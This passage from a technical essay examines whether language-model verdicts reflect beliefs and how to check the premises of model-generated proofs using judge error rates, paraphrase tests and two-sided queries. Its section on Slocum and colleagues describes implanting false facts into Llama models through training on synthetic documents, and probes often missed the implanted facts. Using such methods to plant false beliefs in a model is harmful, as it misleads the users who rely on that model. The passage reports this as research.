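The team then tested whether the models reached these judgments by reasoning about the speaker. They described twelve situations to the models and asked how likely Robin was to say each of four things. Separately, they gave them Moore's sentence and asked which situations Robin might be in. A model that reasons about the speaker should pick only situations where it expected Robin to say that sentence.

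Most of the models were inconsistent. In one situation, Robin's evidence shows that the statement is true, but Robin believes it is false, as someone might read the safety reports on a glass walkway and still expect it to give way. Given this situation, most of the models expected Robin to deny the statement and ruled out Moore's sentence. But when they started from Moore's sentence, they accepted the same situation as a possible source of it. With reasoning on, the models accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations they should have excluded, depending on the model family. Moore's name appeared in more than 89% of the reasoning traces from the Qwen models and Haiku. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and apply a remembered rule, though they caution that such traces may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

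This is good evidence that models have learned how people connect assertion with belief, at least for simple English sentences. It is little evidence that a model's own yes expresses a belief, since every question was about Robin. A model could have learned that speakers should believe what they assert and still output "yes" for "Copper is magnetic" because it is biased towards that answer. Philosophers also disagree about whether a language model can assert anything. If a program compares the raw scores for "yes" and "no" and takes the higher one, the result may be more like the line on the worksheet than like Robin's sincere statement.

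### Beliefs over a growing conversation

People mostly keep the same beliefs from one day to the next and change them when they learn something. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether models must meet a similar standard, and other researchers have begun to measure whether they do.

Such measurements are hard to interpret if a model changes its answer because it has made a mistake. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process*, avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which any option counts as correct, so the model's skill at the task doesn't affect the result. They check whether the model's belief stays consistent after the context grows.

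Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but the models with this training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues take this as a sign that consistent beliefs and surface consistency need not go together. When a question has no wrong answer, little favors one option over another, so a model's choice is probably less firm than its judgment of "Steel is a metal".

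In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model secretly pick a target and answer yes-or-no questions about it, as in a guessing game. They distinguish contradictions between answers from a change in the unstated target, and report that current models often lack a stable internal state to anchor their answers. The answers in such a game could all be consistent even if the model had never settled on a target.

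Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Illusions of Confidence?* that a model may answer a factual question the same way every time and still abandon the answer after mild interference from the context. They therefore judge a belief by how well it fits the model's answers about related facts. Repeating the question is an easy test for the best models. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that they rarely contradict themselves when researchers ask the same question several times, although models with narrow additional training often do.

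### Testing a belief by what the model does with it

Researchers can study how a model uses a belief by giving it a new one and checking where the belief affects its answers. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They compared three methods: a persuasive instruction in the prompt, a direct edit to the model's weights, and further training on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the falsehood as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

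They then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact but didn't ask about it. For the cake temperature, the model wrote code for a smart oven, described safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimated what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, classified each response as fitting the false fact or the true one, and the team left out ambiguous responses.

Both the instruction and the synthetic documents led the model to use most of the false facts in its work, while direct editing largely failed. The team then challenged the model, for instance by telling it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. The model given the instruction often gave up the false fact, while the model trained on documents usually kept it, except for some of the most blatant falsehoods. So using a statement in a task isn't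 proof of belief either, because the model may only be following its instructions.

In a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the team trained probes specifically to detect the implanted falsehoods. When the model had learned the falsehoods from training documents, the probes still missed three of the five false claims about events before its knowledge cut-off and all of those about later events. They caught most of the less plausible claims.

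One blatant falsehood that Slocum and colleagues implanted was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. After training on documents, the model used this law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. A question about whether a premise is true could get either answer, depending on which task it resembled more. These facts were implanted, and the contradictions in narrowly trained models are a reason not to assume that facts from ordinary training behave the same way.

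In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) studied models without implanting any beliefs in them. They tested whether a single number, the model's degree of belief that something is true, could predict its answers to many different questions. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they collected 16 outputs from the model, including stated probabilities, practical decisions and bets.

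For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is:

log-odds of deciding yes = a + b × log-odds of z

- z is the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, which the researchers infer from its other answers.
- a sets how much belief this particular question requires before the model leans towards yes.
- b is how closely the decision follows the belief.

When a is 0 and z is 0.8, the model decides yes 80% of the time if b is 1 and about 98% of the time if b is 3. If b is 0, the decision does not depend on the belief.

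For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well. The concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values, was between 0.8 and 0.95. The predictions remained accurate for kinds of instruction and subject areas that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. The index was much lower for weaker models.

On this approach, a verdict is a noisy measurement of a belief, and some questions measure the belief better than others. Asking for a probability worked relatively well, especially with capable models. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs changed noticeably while a model reasoned, so a yes after long reasoning may express a belief that the model did not have when it was asked. Their test rewards predictable behaviour, not correct beliefs, and it covers uncertain individual cases rather than general facts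 like those in Entailer's proofs.

### Four yeses out of five

Suppose a model affirms "Pewter is mostly tin" in four wordings and denies it in a fifth. A defender of Entailer's definition of belief can reply that a definition only has to be useful and openly stated, and that Tafjord and colleagues stated theirs. If the purpose is to explain why the program kept a premise, the model's yes is the whole explanation. Some philosophers take a similar view of belief in general, comparing beliefs to the equator, which helps people say true things about where countries are even though it isn't a line on the ground.

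The definition gives no answer about pewter until the developer picks a wording. Under any of the first four, the model believes the statement, and under the fifth it doesn't. A better operational definition would use the share of wordings that get a yes, here 0.8. This is just as open, and it helps predict the answer to a new wording. If every share was equally likely beforehand and the wordings are interchangeable, the chance that a sixth wording also gets a yes is (4 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 71%. But the share doesn't predict whether the model will treat pewter as mostly tin when someone asks how hot a pewter cup can safely get. A reader who learns that the model "believes" the premise would expect it to do so.

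The opposite reply is that if irrelevant wording can change the verdict, there is no fact about what the model believes. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, the best-known interpretationists, accept that two incompatible interpretations may fit someone's behaviour equally well, and that neither is then the correct one. In the pewter case, perhaps the model believes the statement and the fifth wording misled it, or perhaps it doesn't and the other four wordings led it to say yes.

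These two interpretations seldom fit equally well once the developer knows how the model treats other statements. Suppose the model says yes to 90% of the statements it judges true and 30% of those it judges false, and its errors on different wordings are independent. Four yeses and one no then favour the first interpretation by about 12 to 1:

(0.9⁴ × 0.1) / (0.3⁴ × 0.7) ≈ 11.6

Now suppose the model leans heavily towards yes, with rates of 95% and 85%. The ratio becomes:

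(0.95⁴ × 0.05) / (0.85⁴ × 0.15) ≈ 0.52

The same five answers now count slightly against belief, because for such a model the single no is more informative than the four yeses.

This calculation assumes that the model has a judgment behind its verdicts, which the second reply denies. Smolin and Wilder's results support this assumption for capable models, at least on the tasks they tested, but much less for weak ones. The developer can look for more evidence about pewter by asking the model about the opposite statement or giving it a task that depends on the answer.

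If that evidence is also divided, the model may be what Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, calls an "in-between" case, in which it is not quite right either to ascribe the belief or to deny it. The second reply is therefore right that "Does it believe this?" may have no plain answer, but the developer can still measure in which wordings and tasks the model affirms the statement. Reporting the four yeses out of five, together with how often the model affirms false statements in the same wordings, would be more informative than reporting that the model believes pewter is mostly tin.

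## What unreliable verdicts do to a proof

A proof needs all of its premises, so one wrong or unstable verdict can spoil it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each yes has a 0.9 probability of staying yes when the question is reworded. If rewording affects six premises independently, the probability that all six verdicts stay yes is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If rewording flips either all six verdicts or none, the probability is 0.9.

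Real failures are probably partly shared across premises and partly independent. A new wording can change the threshold offset, which moves the margins of all the premises in the same direction, but an unfamiliar term affects only the premise that contains it. Some verdicts will change either way. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that, on all four tasks it tested, rewording a judge's prompt reduced agreement more than sampling noise did.

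### How many accepted premises are true

A yes can survive every rewording and still be wrong. Suppose that half of the premises a model writes are true, and that the check passes 95% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 premises, it accepts 475 true ones and 100 false ones, so an accepted premise is true with probability 475/575, or 0.83. Four accepted premises are all true with probability 0.47 if their errors are independent. In general:

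accuracy of accepted premises = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

- b is the share of candidate premises that are true.
- H and F are the hit rate and false-alarm rate from signal detection theory, here 0.95 and 0.20.

With the same H and F, the accuracy is 0.95 if 80% of the candidates are true, but only 0.54 if 20% are. A program that tries to prove every answer option will often have mostly false candidates when it works on a wrong option, because few true premises support a false conclusion. The 90% accuracy reported for Entailer's premises comes only from proofs of correct answers, so it is probably higher than the accuracy across all its proofs.

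The next table applies the formula to the error rates of two real judges, assuming that half the candidates are true. The judges in *Beyond Consensus* checked feedback on student programs. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. Human raters considered 72% of those answers correct. The grader passed 85% of the correct answers and 3% of the incorrect ones.

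| Judge | True items passed | False items passed | Accepted item is true | Four accepted items are all true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 20% | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Always says yes | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| *Beyond Consensus* | 96% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 85% | 3% | 0.96 | 0.86 |

The grader of legal answers rejected more correct items than any other judge in the table, but its acceptances are the strongest evidence that an item is correct. Neither real judge was checking the premises of a proof, so the table shows how much the false-alarm rate matters but not what rate to expect in that task.

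A developer can't work out the accuracy from the share of premises that pass. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that a judge's raw score tends to be too high when few items are correct and too low when most are. Anyone who knows H and F can correct for this. If a is the share of items that pass, then:

b = (a − F) / (H − F)

Feng and colleagues used a language model judge that accepted 84% of the commonsense premises in their tax-law set. If that judge had the error rates of the invented example, 85% of all the premises and 97% of the accepted ones were true. If it had the rates from *Beyond Consensus*, only 43% of all the premises and 49% of the accepted ones were true. For a model that always answers yes, H and F are equal and the formula divides by zero, so the acceptance rate gives no information about how many premises are true.

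A small set of labelled examples can be enough to estimate the error rates. *Beyond Consensus* reports that a correction based on a small set of human labels reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid outputs to 1.2%, half that of the best voting method.

### From premise to conclusion

A false premise doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) classifies the errors of five models and includes a separate category for correct conclusions drawn from false premises. Premise errors were common, affecting about 65% of the reasoning chains from Llama 3 8B, the worst of the five.

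The opposite problem is a step that follows validly from a false statement. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls this an accumulation error. Its method links each step to the earlier steps it depends on, checks the step against those alone, and traces the links to find valid steps that rest on faulty ones.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue et al., 2025) describes ARES, a program that turns the same idea into a probability. ARES starts with a probability for each premise and includes the premise at random with that probability. A language model then scores whether the next step follows from what has been kept, and ARES keeps the step with a probability equal to that score. It continues to the end of the chain and averages over many runs.

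Suppose a conclusion needs two premises that each have a 0.83 chance of being true, and the model gives the inference 0.95 when both premises are present and 0.10 otherwise. The conclusion then scores about 0.68. Entailer instead multiplies the model's own direct scores, so if those were 0.99 for each premise, the proof would score 0.93. The first score is lower because it uses the measured accuracy of accepted premises instead of the model's confidence.

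For a ten-step chain, about 300 runs are enough to bring all ten estimates within 0.1 of their exact values with 95% probability. This guarantee covers only the averaging. You et al. assume that something outside the program has established that the starting premises are true, which is what premise vetting is supposed to do.

ARES did best on very long synthetic chains, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms) of 90.3%, 27.6 points above earlier methods. On PRMBench, a set of reasoning chains with labelled errors, having the language model read the whole chain worked about as well as ARES with GPT-4o-mini and better than ARES with Qwen3-4B.

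### Choosing the best-looking proof

Entailer generates six candidate proofs for a hypothesis and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores contain random error, the chosen proof's score is likely to be too high. If all six proofs are equally good and their errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, the chosen proof's score will be too high by about 1.27 standard deviations on average.

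If every proof should score 0.70 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds, a winning proof with the average error for a winner would score about 0.81. If the program picks the best of 24 proofs across four answer options, the winner's average error grows to about 1.95 standard deviations and its score to about 0.86.

Entailer gives each premise below the top hypothesis the higher of its direct score and its proof score. If both scores are equally good estimates with independent errors, the higher one is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Entailer then multiplies this inflated score into the proof score one level up.

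Picking the highest-scoring proof can still help, because real candidates differ in quality. Tafjord and colleagues found that choosing among six candidates always gave slightly more accurate answers than taking the first one. But the program shouldn't report the chosen proof's score as the probability that the proof is right.

Repeated attempts also weaken a plain yes-or-no check. Suppose a program generates six candidate proofs of a false conclusion, each with one true and one false premise. In the invented example, the check passes 95% of true premises and 20% of false ones. If the errors are independent and the inferences look valid, each candidate passes with probability 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. The chance that at least one of the six passes is 1 − 0.81⁶, or 72%, so a check that stops 80% of false premises would still usually let the program "prove" the false conclusion.

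Letting a model revise an argument until it passes has a similar effect. When Feng and colleagues showed the model why its reasoning had failed, the share of arguments that passed rose by 46% in relative terms, while the share that both passed and reached the right answer rose by 41%. Revision mostly produced better arguments, but a pass was probably a little less reliable than before.

The usual remedy for this kind of bias is to measure the selected option again. After choosing a proof, the program can ask about its premises in wordings that it didn't use in the selection. This removes the effect of luck in the first scores, but not errors that the wordings share. A program that stores and reuses its first verdict on each premise, as Allen and colleagues' program does, needs to bypass the stored verdicts for this second check.

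Using other models to make the selection can also help. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 answers written by one strong model. On all seven benchmarks, choosing by consensus across several models gave the right answer 1 to 27 percentage points more often than using one model as the verifier. The models chose final answers and did not check premises.

### Building a stricter check

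A developer can lower the false-alarm rate by combining several precautions:

1. Quote the premise in full and ask a plain, positive question about it.
2. Leave out the hypothesis, the chosen answer and anything else that hints at the desired verdict.
3. Ask in several paraphrases, such as five, each in a new session.
4. Ask about the opposite statement too, and count a "no" to it as support for the premise.
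5. Choose how much support to require by testing the whole procedure on premises with known answers.
6. Abstain when the answers conflict, and look the premise up or leave it out of the proof.

The program asks the model about a premise and its opposite in separate queries, and accepts the premise only if the model answers yes to the premise and no to the opposite. If a model answers yes to everything, the program accepts no premises, because the model also answers yes to every opposite.

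For a better model, suppose the second query also passes 95% of true premises and 20% of false ones, with errors independent of the first query's. Then 90% of true premises (0.95²) and 4% of false ones (0.20²) pass both queries. The share of accepted premises that are true rises from 0.83 to 0.96, and the chance that four accepted premises are all true rises from 0.47 to 0.84. The second query rejects about one in twenty of the true premises that the first accepts. The chance that a false conclusion gets a passing proof in six attempts falls from 72% to 20%.

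The result depends on what "the same rates" means. If the model instead answers yes to 95% of true sentences and 20% of false ones, including the opposites, it wrongly affirms the opposites of one in five true premises. The check then passes only 76% of true premises and 1% of false ones, for an accuracy of 0.99. A developer has to measure the error rates for the two questions separately.

A two-sided check accepts a conclusion only if the model answers yes to the original question and no to its negated form. It rejects every conclusion when a model always says yes, but it can still accept invalid ones when a model almost always does. In the logic experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, by Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), Qwen3-0.6B affirmed all 1,200 conclusions. When asked the negated question, it said no for only 40 of them, and 32 of those were invalid. A two-sided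 check would have accepted exactly these 40 conclusions, so 80% of what it accepted would have been wrong.

A model's errors on paraphrases of one sentence are unlikely to be independent. If they were, using paraphrases would be even more effective. A program that required at least four yeses from five wordings would pass 98% of true premises and 0.7% of false ones, and over 99% of the premises it accepted would be true.

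The developer can set the cut-off on the number of supporting answers or on an average score. The labelled premises should include plenty of plausible falsehoods. If none of 60 false premises passes, the false-alarm rate is probably below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 false premises, again with none passing.

### What the stricter checks achieved

Allen and colleagues tested a method close to the two-sided check. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 800 questions, each paired with a short answer. Half of the answers were correct. One prompt asked the model to verify the answer, and another asked it to refute it. The program gave a definite verdict only if exactly one of the two attempts succeeded.

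This raised the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, by an average of 0.062 compared with a single query. For the three larger models, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.70 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and from 0.66 to 0.74 on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. But the two-sided check gave no verdict on 46% of the pairs, and its score covers only the pairs it decided. In the invented example with pass rates of 95% and 20%, the check would leave only 21% of pairs undecided.

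At that rate of abstention, a proof with four premises would get a definite verdict on all four only about 9% of the time, if the abstentions are independent. Premises such as "Steel is a metal" should do much better than questions from GPQA. VeriCoT, the program by Feng and colleagues, shows the same trade-off for whole arguments, although it also rejects reasoning that it can't translate into logic:

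| Question set | Arguments that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

The gain was large for logic puzzles, where the premises are in the problem, and only about 3 points in biomedicine.

The undecided pairs in the experiment by Allen and colleagues differed between model families. About 30% of all pairs were both verified and refuted. In a breakdown by topic for SimpleQA, the GPT models did both 59% of the time and almost never did neither. The Claude models did both 20% of the time and neither 30% of the time. A program can treat these cases differently, because a model that does both may be too prone to complete whatever task it gets, while one that does neither may lack the knowledge.

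Searching for evidence on both a claim and its negation before a model judges the claim has had mixed results. In *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026), Llama 70B's accuracy on scientific claims rose from 55% to 61% with evidence from Google and from 60% to 62% with PubMed, but fell from 43% to 23% with Wikipedia.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested voting over paraphrases of a judge's prompt. The results matched human scores best when the program kept only the items on which more than half the paraphrases agreed. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.54 for a simple average. Much of the benefit seems to come from leaving out the disputed items. When the program kept those items and gave them the average score, it beat simple averaging on only one of three datasets.

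Voting among models can be worse than using the best one alone. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), three models judged whether translations of text into formal logic were right. On all four benchmarks, the majority vote had a lower balanced accuracy than the best single judge (62% against 73% on one benchmark). Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to right and wrong translations, so a judge that always outputs yes scores 50%.

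A majority vote is also a weak way to find faults, because one model may flag an error that the others miss. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), 86% to 93% of the reasoning steps that a majority flagged were in fact faulty, but the vote found only 38% to 63% of the faulty steps. Pooling every fault that any model reported did much better overall. *Beyond Consensus* likewise found that letting a minority of judges veto an item worked better than a majority vote, though the judges' weakness at spotting invalid items still limited it. This is a reason to let one or two noes block a premise instead of requiring a majority.

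### When the errors are shared

The two-sided check raised the accuracy from 0.83 to 0.96 only because its errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), the share of false premises that pass both queries is:

F² + ρF(1 − F)

The same formula with H gives the share of true premises that pass both. With the rates of the invented example:

| Correlation | Accepted premise is true | Four accepted premises are all true |
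|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.47 |

At a correlation of 1, the second query repeats the first and adds nothing.

The two middle values come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who measured how often judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each, had an average correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56. These three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote, at 93.3%, was hardly better than one of them alone.

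Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose votes have a correlation of 0.21 provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, and adding more judges at the same correlation would never raise that number to 5. The number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Two judges with the same prompt style were no more likely to share errors than two with different styles. Using models from different companies may not reduce shared errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but in the newer study, errors were about as correlated among frontier models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Errors were much less correlated between frontier and small open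 models (0.07), but a panel that mixed the two was slightly less accurate than a panel of the three frontier models from different companies.

These correlations are between different judges, and one model's answers to a statement and its opposite may be correlated differently. The two-sided check catches the error when a general lean towards yes makes the model affirm both, but it can't when the model has a fact wrong, because the model then affirms the falsehood and denies the truth.

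### False beliefs that pass every check

Repeated questions cannot catch a falsehood, such as "Copper is magnetic", if the model judges every paraphrase of it true and its opposite false. Suppose half of the candidate premises are true and 4% of the false ones are of this kind. Even if a check accepts every true premise and rejects all the other false ones, only 1/1.04, or about 96%, of the premises it accepts are true. A stricter check can lower that share. If it rejects 30% of the true premises but still accepts the same falsehoods, the share falls to 0.70/0.74, or about 95%.

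Only evidence from outside the model can remove these errors, whether it comes from a document, a person or another model that didn't learn the same falsehood. The program also needs a rule for missing evidence. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopaedia articles that a language model wrote, uses the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". Its prompt allows "refuted" only if the evidence contradicts the claim, because a judge without this rule tends to mark as false any claim that the evidence doesn't mention.

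Looking up every candidate would take a lot of time, and so would asking the full series of questions. Testing five paraphrases of a premise and five of its opposite takes ten calls to the model. With four answer options, six candidate proofs per option and two premises per proof, the first level alone would take 480 calls, compared with 48 if the model were asked about each premise once. Entailer already needed about six minutes per question for proofs up to three levels deep.

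To save calls and lookups, the program can use one plain query per premise during the search and reserve the ten calls and the lookup for the premises of the winning proof. For a proof with two premises, this adds only 20 calls and two lookups. If the winning proof fails, the program can try the runner-up, but it should limit the number of attempts because each one increases the chance of accepting a false conclusion.
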